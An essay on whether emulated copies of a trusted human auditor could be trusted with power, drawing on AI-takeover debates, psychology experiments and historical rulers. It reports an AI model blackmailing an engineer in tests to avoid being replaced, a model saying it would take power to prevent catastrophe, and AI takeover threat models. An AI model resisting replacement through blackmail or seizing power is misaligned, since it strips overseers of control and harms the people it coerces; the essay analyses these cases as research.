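Part of the appeal of copying a person is the belief that human motives are safer than a machine's. Tom Davidson questioned this in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, January 2025), which compares an AI seizing power with a human doing so with AI's help.

Davidson expects the average future AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human does. Evolution rewarded selfishness whenever people could get away with it, and everyday life still rewards some of it. Developers can watch an AI far more closely and try to reward only good behaviour. But the relevant comparison is between an AI and a human who have each seized power, and seizing power is evidence of bad character in both.

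Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. An AI takeover would mean that the AI's developers had failed at something important, but they might have given it decent values and failed only to make it accept correction. A human takeover would probably involve someone unusually self-absorbed, manipulative or callous, who may also be sadistic or want revenge. Davidson thinks an AI would be less likely to have those motives or to make disastrous mistakes.

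He also gives reasons for doubt. Developers will probably train future AIs mostly on automated tasks that reward success, and less on kindness. A human ruler with a secure position and plenty of resources might also have less reason to mistreat people. That last point would hardly apply to a copy that someone could switch off, because its position wouldn't be secure.

Commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disputed several steps in its argument. One argued that AIs don't face the same incentives as people, and that AI agents in a human position would often behave as humans do. Another pointed out that networks often learn goals their trainers never intended. One network meant to recognise tumours had learned to recognise measuring rulers. Such goals might be nothing like human ones and could lead to extinction, which almost no competent person wants.

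In a related exchange, one commenter thought an unconstrained human would keep other people around because, beyond physical needs, people mostly want things from each other, such as love, admiration or fear. Someone replied that a ruler could also satisfy such wants by making everyone cower, and might come to prefer AI companions. Both seem right to me. Wanting other people to exist makes a ruler less likely to cause extinction, but it doesn't prevent tyranny.

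A faithful copy has human motives and some of a machine's advantages, so neither side of Davidson's comparison fully describes it. Davidson is optimistic about AI mainly because developers can reward kindness. They can't do that with the copy, because training it to be kinder than the auditor would make it unfaithful. However, a government chose the auditor for a good record, while Davidson's human usurpers choose themselves, which is some reason to trust the auditor more. How much more depends on whether the auditor ever had a real chance to abuse power.

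An AI with strange motives would not necessarily be safer than a copy of an ambitious person. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith says such an AI might be reliable enough to use, just as image classifiers can be even though they make some mistakes no human would make. But he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such an AI to turn down chances for power once it is smarter than people.

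### Drives that language models may have inherited

Language models learn mostly from human writing, so they might have picked up human self-preservation or love of power, but the evidence for this is suggestive at best.

*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists worrying behaviour by Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released that year. The list includes blackmail, scheming and writing worms, which are programs that spread themselves between computers. The blackmail occurred in tests set in a fictional company, which gave the model information that an engineer was about to replace it.

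The website presents these incidents as signs of strange drives that only usually coincide with helpfulness, but a human might also blackmail someone who was about to get rid of them. The model might have learned to do this from stories about desperate people or about computers that refuse to be switched off. It might have worked out that it couldn't finish its task after being replaced. Training for reward might also have encouraged the blackmail. The incident alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Running the same test on a model before and after its reward training would help, since only the earlier version would be close to a pure imitator.

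However, the finding that models share money more fairly than people do is some evidence that they don't simply inherit human greed. One commenter on Davidson's argument guessed that Claude is more altruistic than the typical Western person, and that most other models are about the same as people or a bit worse. The commenter also noted that the models have nothing at stake, since they can't spend what they win.

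Asking a model whether it would take power isn't very informative either. Another commenter asked Claude Sonnet 3.6, an older model, whether a more powerful version of itself would serve as temporary guardian of a world government. It replied that it would be extremely hesitant, but would take power if convinced that this was necessary to prevent catastrophe. It promised to work towards handing power back, and mentioned the risk that power would corrupt its values. Yudkowsky's young reformer would sincerely express the same admirable sentiments, and a model with no drives could also produce them after training on many speeches by reluctant leaders.

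A language-model copy of the auditor may also have different drives from the auditor. Thirty years of audit reports contain nothing about being deleted, so the model would have to infer the auditor's attitude, partly from how machines behave in fiction, and might value its own survival more or less than the auditor would. A few long interviews with the auditor about death, ownership and being one of a thousand copies would at least give it better evidence.

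## What experiments show about people given power

The auditor has never had authority to halt any project in the country, so no record shows how the auditor would use it. But for decades psychologists have given other people small amounts of power and recorded what they did. In many of these experiments, the researchers assigned the power at random, so ruthless people seeking out power can't explain any bad behaviour in them.

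### How researchers study power

The most direct experiments assign people a role. In *From power to action*, Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) gave some participants power in a group task and then had everyone play a simulated game of blackjack. Those with power were more likely to take another card. If researchers assign the roles at random, the groups should have similar personalities on average, so a clear difference in behaviour probably comes from the role. However, the power is usually slight and ends within the hour.

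A simpler method is to ask some people to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* describes an experiment in which students did this and then drew an alien creature. Those who had recalled being powerless tended to borrow the wings from an example they had seen, while those who had recalled having power ignored the example. Recall experiments can show that thinking about power changes what people do for a few minutes, but not that holding power changes what they do.

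Researchers can also ask employees about their rank at work and compare senior people with junior ones. This measures real power that people may have held for years, but senior people differ from junior ones in many other ways. If managers cheat more, it may be because power corrupted them or because people who cheat are more likely to be promoted.

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, warn that role-playing and recall exercises both give participants clues about the purpose of the study. A student told they are the manager may behave as they think managers are supposed to.

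Many experiments also compare powerful people with powerless ones and include no one in between, so a difference between the groups may come from the effects of powerlessness. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* links low power to telling more lies that make the liar look good. A copy would be both powerful and powerless, because it would have authority over other people's projects but not over the computer it runs on.

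Later studies failed to reproduce some well-known results. In 2012 Burgmer and Englich reported that recalling a time when they had power made people much better at golf and darts. The difference was about 0.7 standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) tested 603 people and found a difference of only 0.09, so the true difference could easily be zero. In the first replication experiment, independent readers thought the essays about power described far more powerful people than the control essays did, but the people who wrote about power reported having felt hardly more in charge than the control writers. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the "power posing" experiment with a larger group in 2015. People who stood in expansive postures said they felt more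 powerful but took no more risks.

Golf putting has little to do with ethics, but much of the research on power and morality uses the same recall exercise as the putting study, so its results are somewhat suspect until someone reproduces them with another method.

### Approach and inhibition

Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the most influential theory of these effects in 2003. According to their approach-inhibition theory, power makes people pay more attention to rewards, think more automatically, feel better and act with less restraint. Lack of power makes people watch for threats, think more carefully, feel worse and hold back.

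Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues (2025) tested the theory in *The approach-inhibition theory of power*, a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* that pools 1,712 effects from earlier studies, covering 813 separate samples and 269,534 participants. They found good support for the theory, with stronger support for the approach half than for the inhibition half. Power raises people's interest in rewards more than it lowers their attention to threats. It also seems to affect behaviour mostly through emotion, and less through how people think. An emulation detailed enough to have the auditor's moods would presumably react this way too.

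Lead author Tyler Sabey compares power to caffeine in the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder*, saying that power magnifies what is already there. People with power are more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive, take risks and sexually harass someone.

Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, pooled 154 studies because some had contradicted the theory. The size of the analysis makes it hard to believe that power and behaviour are unrelated. But these are associations, and cheerful people who chase rewards may also be more likely to win power. A lack of restraint also isn't the same as corruption, since an unrestrained person might give away a fortune. An essay in Fair Observer goes much further, claiming that power makes people more likely to lie, cheat and shoplift, and that absolute power corrupts absolutely, though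 no experiment has given anyone absolute power.

If Sabey is right about magnification, the government needs to know about faults in the auditor that have so far been too small to matter. An auditor with a slight vindictive streak may have expressed it for thirty years in sharply worded footnotes, while a copy could express it by halting a project.

### Generosity with and without an audience

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 effects from 14,871 people whom researchers had made to feel more or less powerful and then given a chance to help, donate or cooperate. On average, feeling powerful made no significant difference to how kindly they acted.

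The effect of feeling powerful did seem to depend on whether anyone was watching. When other people could see the behaviour, those who felt powerful were more generous by 0.75 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.17). When nobody could see it, they were less generous by 0.37, but the interval ran from −0.76 to 0.02, so this difference could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the pattern suggests that powerful people are generous partly for show. That would be a problem for the government, because people working at human speed could watch only a tiny part of what the copies do.

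Zhu and colleagues could classify only 23 of the 106 effects by visibility, 10 as visible and 13 as hidden. Their data table also seems to contain errors. Five of the 13 hidden effects have a negative estimate beside an interval that is mostly or entirely positive. One row gives an estimate of −0.86 with an interval from 0.40 to 1.32, which is impossible. Zhu and colleagues may have deliberately reversed the sign of some estimates, because the original experiments measured selfishness, and forgotten to reverse the intervals. But if the intervals have the correct sign, a simple average of the 13 effects changes from −0.41 to +0.14, and the hidden effects no longer show selfishness on average.

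Four of the ten visible effects look like two experiments counted twice, once from an unpublished work and once from a published paper with the same group sizes and the same proportion of women. These four include the three largest effects. Removing all four lowers the simple average from 0.99 to 0.62, so an audience probably still has an effect. Rows elsewhere in the table have mismatched signs, so the overall result may also be inaccurate.

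Some evidence goes against the idea that powerful people help only to impress others. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) focuses on help that does not raise the helper's own status, and reports that greater power increases helping more than higher status does.

### Leaders who divide money

The experiments most useful to the government involve real money and real victims. For *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and randomly appointed 162 of them as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to pay themselves and either one or three followers, who sat in the same room and had no say.

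By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points, in which case the followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders could also take an extra 150 points, in which case the followers lost 180 in total. Both selfish options therefore reduced the group's total earnings. Bendahan and colleagues counted a leader as more powerful if they had more followers or more options.

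Giurge and colleagues later ran nearly the same experiment and analyzed data from 149 leaders. The table shows the share of leaders who chose a selfish option. The figures for Bendahan and colleagues are estimates from their statistical model, and those for Giurge and colleagues are simple percentages.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
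| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

Having the fourth option made leaders more selfish in both experiments, but having more followers did so only in the first. The effect of the fourth option stopped being significant when Giurge and colleagues put back 14 leaders whom they had excluded because their sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity. They suggest that leaders may behave better when they can work out who their followers are. The copies would know most of the people they affect only from documents.

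It is tempting to conclude that power weakened the leaders' consciences, and Bendahan and colleagues start from a model in which it does. In slightly different notation, a leader's satisfaction from taking an amount *x* is

$$U(x)=M+rx-\delta(P)\max(x-n,\,0)$$

where *M* is the leader's starting money, *r* is the gain from each unit taken, *n* is the most that other people consider acceptable, and δ(*P*) is the guilt for each unit beyond that. They assume that δ falls as power *P* rises. This goes further than the calculation about seizing power in the previous section, which treated conscience as fixed.

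In this model, guilt is proportional to the amount taken. A leader who wouldn't take 50 points wouldn't take 150 either, so if a bigger prize makes more leaders selfish, δ must have fallen. But many people's guilt doesn't work that way. Suppose someone feels a fixed amount of guilt for breaking a norm, equivalent to losing 100 points (an invented figure). They would refuse 50 points but accept 150, without any change in their conscience.

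The results of Giurge and colleagues fit this simpler explanation quite well. About 25% of leaders with three options took the extra 50 points, compared with 29% of those with four. Another 22% of those with four options took the new, larger prize of 150, which accounts for most of the additional selfishness. Adding followers also changes more than the leader's power, because the same selfish choice takes 60 points from a lone follower but only 20 from each of three.

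These experiments show that people with more power over others behave worse, but not that their values have changed. For some purposes this distinction hardly matters, because the authority to halt any project is a very large new option, and the copies would have it whether or not it changed their values.

Bendahan and colleagues then ran a second, longer experiment. Before appointing any leaders, they set a standard by asking the participants what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% approved of the selfish option, and every leader was told this result. The 168 leaders then divided money over 15 rounds in three stages. Of these leaders, 72 were chosen at random to receive two more followers in the second stage and the very selfish option in the third.

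Among leaders who had rejected the selfish choice beforehand, 47% of those with low power and only 19% of those with high power never made that choice during the last two stages. More than half of even the low-power leaders, who controlled one stranger's pay, broke the rule they had just endorsed. An auditor's sincere statement about how the copies should behave is therefore weak evidence of how they will behave.

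Who holds power may also depend on how people compete for it. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members' Decision-Making Behavior*, had 116 students in China compete for the right to divide 30 units of money. In some sessions students reported their own dice rolls and could lie, although the software recorded the true numbers. Those who won by lying gave less to their partners. Students lied less when the partner could veto the division and leave both with nothing. Their reports were off by an average of 2.17 with a veto and 2.63 without one, on a scale from 0 to 10. The liars may have been greedier to begin with, so this doesn't prove that winning by deceit makes people less generous. But a veto seems to make power less attractive to people who would cheat to get it.

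### Does power change people or reveal them?

*Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the research, describes evidence that power may change the people who hold it, and evidence that it may instead free them to act on the character they already have.

The answer would affect how the government runs the copies. If power reveals character, a short trial with real authority would show what the auditor is like, and the result should hold for the rest of the run. If power changes people, a copy could behave perfectly in its first subjective year and badly in its twentieth. Restarting the copy from an earlier saved state would undo such a change, but it would not remove a flaw that was there from the beginning.

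*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) provides good evidence that power reveals character. It studied moral identity, which is how much being a moral person matters to someone's sense of who they are. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a decision, and people with a weak one less alert.

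*Compliant sinners, obstinate saints* (2013) adds that powerful people are more likely to follow their own preferences and ignore how others around them behave, whether ethically or not. If so, power would make an auditor harder to corrupt, but also harder to reform if they were already bad.

Honesty did not protect leaders in the same way, though Bendahan and colleagues had expected it to. Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire made fewer selfish choices at the start, but as their power grew, their selfishness grew about as much as everyone else's.

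In an invented example, an honest person without power makes two selfish choices in every ten, and a less honest person makes five. If power adds two selfish choices for everybody, they end up at four and seven, and copying the honest person only reduces the government's problem. If power magnifies character, they might end up at one and seven, and the government can solve much of its problem by copying the honest person.

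Neither study settles this. DeCelles and colleagues studied people's sense of power, while Bendahan and colleagues gave participants actual control over money, which is closer to the copies' situation. But detecting whether honesty changes the effect of power takes far more people than detecting the effect itself, so with 168 leaders, Bendahan and colleagues could have missed a moderate protective effect.

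They did find that power increased selfishness more than twice as fast in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) reports similar findings on entitlement and willingness to exploit others. Anyone emulating a brain without its body would have to decide what hormone levels to give it. Lowering testosterone might make the copy safer, but the copy would no longer be faithful to the auditor.

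A third possibility is that power has little effect, and the problem is the people who want it. In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) ran five studies with 1,366 people to separate the effects of power from those of dominance, the trait of pushing forcefully to get one's way. In one study, 179 employees rolled a virtual die five times and needed a total of 14 to qualify for some well-paid extra work. The software always gave them a total of 12, but 63 of them claimed 14 or more.

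Kim and Guinote found that people with real authority at work lied more often, but were also more dominant on average. Once they took dominance into account, the link between authority and lying was no longer statistically significant. The same happened in a survey of 664 people about breaking Covid-19 lockdown rules. When they assigned power at random, students playing the manager of an art gallery were slightly less willing to excuse rule-bending than students playing the assistant, and adults asked to recall having power were no more likely to cheat on puzzles.

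This supports the claim in their title, that dominance explains dishonesty more consistently than power does, but not the stronger claim that dominance fully accounts for the effect of power. In both the die-rolling study and the lockdown survey, the link with authority shrank by only about a sixth, though that was enough to make it no longer statistically significant. The link between dominance and cheating on the puzzles also lost significance once Kim and Guinote accounted for how motivated people were to do well. People pretending to manage a gallery also have much less to gain than people dividing money.

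Cheating by powerful people probably has two causes. Dominant people are more likely to reach the top and somewhat more likely to cheat, and larger opportunities also tempt people who never sought power. Copying an auditor who has little desire for control should reduce the risk, if anyone can reliably identify such a person, but probably won't remove it.

*Power Increases Hypocrisy* reports another result that would be especially worrying in an inspector, though it needs independent confirmation because one co-author, Diederik Stapel, later admitted inventing data in many studies. In the first of its five experiments, powerful people condemned other people's cheating more than powerless people did, but also cheated more themselves. In the next three, powerful people judged other people's misconduct more strictly than their own. In the last, people with no legitimate claim to their power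 were stricter with themselves than with others. The copies' authority would be legitimate, since a government would grant it.

### The Stanford prison experiment

The most famous experiment on power is among the least informative. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo turned a basement at Stanford University into a mock prison and assigned 24 students to be guards or prisoners. In the usual account, which Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* repeats, the guards quickly became abusive and Zimbardo had to stop the experiment early. Readers often conclude from this that ordinary people become cruel as soon as they get power.

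The French researcher Thibault Le Texier went through the archives and published a very different account in 2019. Zimbardo's team had told the guards what kind of atmosphere to create and suggested ways of doing it. A student acting as warden urged a reluctant guard to be tougher. The harshest guard later said that he had been playing a part modelled on a character in a prison film. Many of the other guards did not behave sadistically.

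The volunteers may not have been typical either. Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland found in 2007 that people who answered an advertisement for a study of "prison life" were more aggressive and authoritarian than people who answered the same advertisement without those words. When Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher set up another mock prison with the BBC, they didn't coach the guards. The guards were uncomfortable with their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them.

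The Stanford experiment therefore provides little evidence about what power does by itself, and better evidence that people will be harsh when someone in charge asks them to be. The government should remember this when it writes the copies' instructions.

### From fifteen minutes to a hundred years

The first experiment by Bendahan and colleagues took about 15 minutes, while each copy of the auditor would run for 100 subjective years, roughly 3.5 million times as long. The stakes in the experiment were also smaller. The most selfish leader earned about $9 more than the most generous one, whereas a copy could decide the fate of a company.

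Laboratory experiments may make people look worse than they are. The followers were anonymous, the leaders would never have to answer to them, and the researchers had printed the selfish option on the instruction sheet, which makes it look permitted. The leaders were also around 21 years old, while the auditor is 55 and has had thirty years to acquire professional habits.

But laboratory experiments also leave out much of what makes power dangerous elsewhere. Participants couldn't use their power to get more of it, and they had no flatterers or rivals. Their power always ended with the session, and they weren't afraid of what would happen when they gave it up.

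In the 15-round experiment, leaders whose power stayed low didn't become more selfish as the rounds went on. The others became more selfish when they received more power, and mainly when they received the new option. This is mildly reassuring, because there was no sign that merely being in charge makes people more selfish over time, but 15 rounds in a laboratory can't rule out a change that takes ten years.

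Averages are also a poor guide to how a lineage will behave. According to the statistical model, by the last stage about 39% of the high-power leaders would choose a selfish option in all five rounds and 22% would never choose one. A government that gave authority to 1,000 different people would get a mixture, and some of the honest ones might report the others, but 1,000 copies of one auditor all start out the same. The government needs to know which kind of person the auditor is, and it can't learn that from an average over Swiss business students.

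Judging by the experiments, the copies will probably act more freely than the auditor on whatever the auditor wants, and each new kind of authority will probably tempt them more than having more people under them. They may behave better when people can see what they do. But the 78% in the table is not the probability that a copy abuses its office, and the share of leaders who kept their word, 19%, is not the share of people who could be trusted with a country.

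Longer experiments with larger stakes would help, particularly if researchers then took the power away to see whether people went back to their old behaviour. But no ethics committee would let a psychologist give someone unchecked power over other people's livelihoods for twenty years. Rulers and senior officials have had such power, but very few of them got it by chance.

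## What rulers and officials did with concentrated power

Political scientists have compiled records of thousands of lesser-known leaders. These records are a better starting point for learning what a typical person does with great power than the stories of Julius Caesar, who became dictator for life, or George Washington, who gave up his command and went home to his farm. People still tell those two stories because they were unusual.

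### Presidents at the end of their last term

A presidential term limit is close to a test of whether powerful people will give up power. It sets a date, known in advance, when a president must leave office, and we can count how many try to stay.

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, found 234 occasions since 2000, in 106 countries, on which a president's last permitted term was due to expire. On 60 of them, about a quarter, somebody made a serious attempt to get round the limit, nearly always for the sitting president, and 40 of the attempts succeeded. Versteeg and colleagues give a higher figure, a third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms, possibly because some of the 234 left office early. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of those presidents tried to stay.

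Ignacio Arana Araya, a political scientist writing on the JOP Blog, gives a similar figure for a longer period. Of 221 presidents in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Asia who faced the end of their terms between 1975 and 2018, 30% tried to extend them. Leaders who had first come to power through democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts. These percentages can't be applied directly to the auditor's copies, but they suggest that a sizable minority of leaders try to hold on to power, rather than nearly all of them or only a few exceptionally bad ones.

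Presidents seem to have based their requests on what they could get. Sixteen of the attempts aimed to abolish the term limit by amending the constitution, and all sixteen succeeded. Another fifteen asked for an additional term, and eleven of those failed. Versteeg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that strong presidents asked for more. If so, presidents who asked for one extra term may have wanted as much as those who abolished the limit but had less power to get it.

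No president in the 60 attempts to evade term limits simply ignored the constitution. Forty of the attempts involved amending it. In the others, presidents wrote a new constitution and restarted the count, asked courts to reinterpret the limit, postponed elections or installed a successor they hoped to control. Versteeg and colleagues attribute this to how clear the rule is, since anyone can count the terms and see that a president has stayed too long. China's government routinely violates the free speech clause of its constitution without amending it, but it did amend the term limit for Xi Jinping.

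According to *The Threat to Latin American Term Limits* (2025), presidents' supporters in Bolivia, El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua have used a newer argument that term limits violate human rights. A copy that would cease to exist when its term ended could make that argument with more force than any president.

When attempts failed, it was usually because large numbers of people resisted. Courts mostly helped the president, and Versteeg and colleagues found only one, Colombia's, that had stopped an attempt. There are more recent exceptions. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026) describes how Senegal's Constitutional Council, with strong support from civil society, prevented President Macky Sall from delaying the 2024 election. In Indonesia, powerful members of the ruling coalition blocked a third term for Joko Widodo. This resistance took time to organise. A protest movement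 that needed two weeks to fill the streets would give a copy running at 100 times human speed nearly four subjective years to prepare.

In a Freedom House report, Grothe and Vaughan count at least 36 countries whose current head of state has changed the rules on terms in office or benefited from such a change. More than 85% of the presidents trying to prolong their rule govern countries that Freedom House rates as Not Free. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2023) links evading term limits to corruption, conflict and coups. It's hard to know how much of this the overstaying caused, because a president can also stay more easily in a country that was never free.

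### What leaving costs

Some rulers stay in office because they enjoy power, and others because they fear what will happen when they lose it. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, presents a dataset of the people who effectively ruled 188 countries between 1875 and 2004. It covers 3,025 spells in office and records how each leader lost power and what happened to them over the following year. Half of the leaders lasted about two years or less, while one in twenty lasted more than 16.

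A regular exit means leaving office under the country's rules, for example by retiring, losing an election or reaching a term limit. An irregular exit usually means a coup, a revolt or an assassination.

| How the leader left | Number | No punishment | Exile | Prison | Death |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Regular exit | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Irregular exit | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
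| Removal by another state | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

Many of the leaders who left office peacefully governed countries where retirement was already safe. A dictator who has jailed the opposition can't get that safety just by resigning. In Haiti, 64% of former leaders suffered exile, prison or death. Goemans and colleagues suggest that people still wanted the job because being out of power may have been even more dangerous, and office at least offered a chance to get rich. A leader who didn't enjoy power could still cling to office for those reasons.

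The copies would face a worse exit than almost any of these leaders. Of the 1,893 leaders who left office by the rules, only three died violently within a year, whereas the government plans to stop running all 1,000 copies on schedule, however well they behave.

We can't tell from Archigos how many leaders gave up power they could have kept, because it counts both voluntary resignations and lost elections as regular exits.

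### How dictators escape their allies

A new dictator usually depends on the people who put him in office. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *How Dictatorships Work*, explain why this can restrain him. After a military coup, many other officers still command armed men, so they can credibly threaten to remove a dictator who ignores them. To restrain him, they must also be able to promise their support if he consults them. A divided officer corps can't keep that promise, because junior officers may stage a coup of their own, so the dictator has less reason to consult anybody.

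Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) say in *Power Concentration* that dictators gather power into their own hands to make themselves more secure. Boix and Svolik (2009) add that rulers abandon power-sharing institutions once the balance of power has shifted far enough in their favour. On this account, a ruler who consults widely in the first year may be doing so because of a threat that will be gone by the tenth year.

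In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda used data from Geddes and colleagues to trace how 466 dictators gained personal control. They looked at eight kinds of step, such as taking charge of the security services, creating a new party or reducing the old party's leadership to a rubber stamp. Four in five dictators took at least one.

Dictators most often began by giving jobs to loyal people. Of the 166 who started this way in civilian government, 83% did so within a year. A lineage could skip this step, since copies of one person would hold all the posts from the start. Few dictators began only with purges, in which they imprisoned or killed officers without a fair trial. The seven who did lasted less than four years on average. Another 29 purged as their second step, about six years after the first, and lasted 16 years on average.

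Dictators who carried out a purge in their seventh year had already survived six, so their long careers don't show that patience helped them. The same problem affects the 93 dictators who took none of the eight steps. Leaving out two exceptions, they lasted only 2.7 years on average. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda leave open whether these dictators fell because they hadn't protected themselves or fell before they got round to it.

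Their data also include Lee Kuan Yew, whom the optimist in Byrnes's dialogue cited as a ruler unspoiled by power. Lee had the lowest score for personal control in the sample, and his only step toward it in 25 years was to promote loyal army officers. He had great power over Singapore, but apparently remained constrained by his own party. His career is better evidence that a ruler can behave reasonably with strong colleagues than without them.

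### Roman dictators

The Roman Republic could give one man emergency powers. A consul, one of the two chief officials elected each year, named a dictator to fight a war or carry out another specific task, for six months at most. Roman historians record dozens of dictators between about 500 and 202 BC, and none of them used the office to become a permanent ruler. According to Livy, Cincinnatus left his plough, won a war and resigned on the sixteenth day, although much of that story may be legend.

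The Roman dictators who resigned on time gave up less than it seems, because they could hardly have kept the power anyway. Their soldiers were citizens who wanted to go home to their own farms. The Senate and the other officials stayed in place throughout, and would have resisted. A dictator who resigned on time also returned to the Senate with a better reputation than before. The resignations are therefore much better evidence that the arrangement worked than that the men had good characters.

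By the first century BC, soldiers often depended on their general for land when they retired, and some would follow him against Rome. Sulla marched on the city twice. In 82 BC he became dictator with no time limit, and he published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. His official task was to write laws and put the state in order. He resigned when he considered the task finished, and died a private citizen in 78 BC.

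In a sense Sulla did what he had said he would do, but he risked very little by giving up power. His enemies were dead, his laws favoured his allies, and thousands of his old soldiers lived on confiscated land and had good reason to protect him. Giving up power at the end is therefore weak evidence that a person used it well.

Caesar had more to lose. In 49 BC his opponents wanted him to give up his army, and some of them intended to put him on trial afterward. Historians disagree about how serious that danger was. Suetonius, writing more than a century later, reports that Caesar looked at his dead opponents after his decisive victory and said they would have condemned him if he hadn't turned to his soldiers for help. Suetonius also reports that Caesar called Sulla ignorant for resigning the dictatorship. Caesar held it first for eleven days, later for a year, then for ten years and finally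 for life. A group of senators killed him within weeks of that last appointment.

The six-month limit worked for about three centuries while other people could enforce it. Once generals had their own armies, the outcome depended on what each man wanted and feared.

### Washington and Mandela

Washington's best opportunity to seize power came in March 1783, nine months before his famous resignation as commander-in-chief. His officers had gone without pay for months, and some were discussing whether to defy Congress. Washington talked them out of it. The year before, he had sharply rebuked an officer who suggested that he become king. By December 1783 most of the soldiers had gone home. If he had tried to keep power then, he would have had to subdue thirteen states with their own militias, without money to pay an army.

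He had promised from the beginning to return to private life, and doing so was not much of a sacrifice, since he had taken no salary as commander and owned a large estate. We learn more about him from the events of March, when he turned down real support that he might have been able to use.

In 1796 no law prevented George Washington from seeking a third term as president. According to WorldAtlas' *Have Any US Presidents Served More Than Two Terms*, he had at first intended to serve only one. By 1796 he was 64 and tired of newspaper attacks. He died in December 1799, so if he had served a third term, he would have died in office and set a very different example for his successors.

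His example influenced later presidents but didn't bind them. Several considered or sought a third term before the Constitution forbade it, according to Axios' *These U.S. presidents considered third terms (before they were illegal)* (2025). Precedent also seems to matter in Africa. African Arguments' *Presidential term limits and the power of precedent* counted fifteen cases in which a president followed a precedent of respecting the limit, and none in which a president broke such a precedent. Filipe Nyusi of Mozambique, whose decision was still uncertain at the time, has since stepped down too.

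Washington twice gave up high office, but he was much less willing to give up power over the people he enslaved. In May 1796, a few months before he published his farewell address, a young woman named Ona Judge escaped from his household in Philadelphia. He spent years trying to get her back. His will freed the people he owned, but only after his wife's death. Anyone who chose to copy him because he had given up office would have copied his unwillingness to free people too.

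Nelson Mandela became president of South Africa in 1994, aged 75, and said early on that he would serve a single term. The constitution allowed him a second, and he would almost certainly have won it. He left office in 1999 and lived until 2013, so unlike Washington, he would have lived to complete the additional term he gave up.

Still, Mandela would have found it difficult to rule without his party. The African National Congress chose Thabo Mbeki as its leader in 1997, when Mbeki was already running much of the government. In 2008, the party made Mbeki resign as president. People around the world also admired Mandela for leaving office.

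An earlier decision is probably better evidence of his character. In 1985, when he had been in prison for over twenty years, the government offered to release him if he rejected violence as a political weapon. He refused, and stayed in prison for another five years. His refusal showed that he would keep a commitment even when breaking it would have freed him, though it didn't test how he would use power.

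Both men said they would leave and then left. Other leaders have made similar statements and stayed. When Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in 1986, he blamed Africa's problems on "leaders who want to overstay in power". As Grothe and Vaughan point out, he is still president at 81. A bad record doesn't prove that a leader will stay, either. Pierre Nkurunziza of Burundi won an unconstitutional third term in 2015, and his security forces shot protesters. He later swore to leave in 2020. Observers suspected a trick, but he didn't stand again.

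### J. Edgar Hoover

Hoover resembles the auditor more than any president does. He was an official, not a politician, and his power came from what he knew about other people. He took over the Bureau of Investigation, later the FBI, in 1924 at 29 and ran it under eight presidents until he died in 1972.

The bureau had a reputation for political spying when Hoover took it over, and he had helped to organise mass arrests of suspected radicals in 1919 and 1920. By his own account, he agreed to lead it only if it stayed out of politics and promoted people on merit. Roger Baldwin, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union, met Hoover the year he took over and decided he had misjudged him.

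Hoover made the FBI more professional, but from 1956 his agents also ran a secret programme, COINTELPRO, to disrupt political groups, including parts of the civil rights movement. In 1964 the bureau sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that he took as an attempt to drive him to suicide. The public learned about the programme only after burglars stole files from an FBI office in 1971.

A president could have dismissed Hoover at any time. Lyndon Johnson instead exempted him from compulsory retirement at 70. Richard Nixon considered removing him in 1971 but did not, partly because he feared how Hoover might retaliate. Resigning would have meant giving up the work Hoover had done all his adult life, and a successor could have opened his files. After Hoover died, his secretary destroyed many of them. In 1976 Congress limited future FBI directors to ten years in office.

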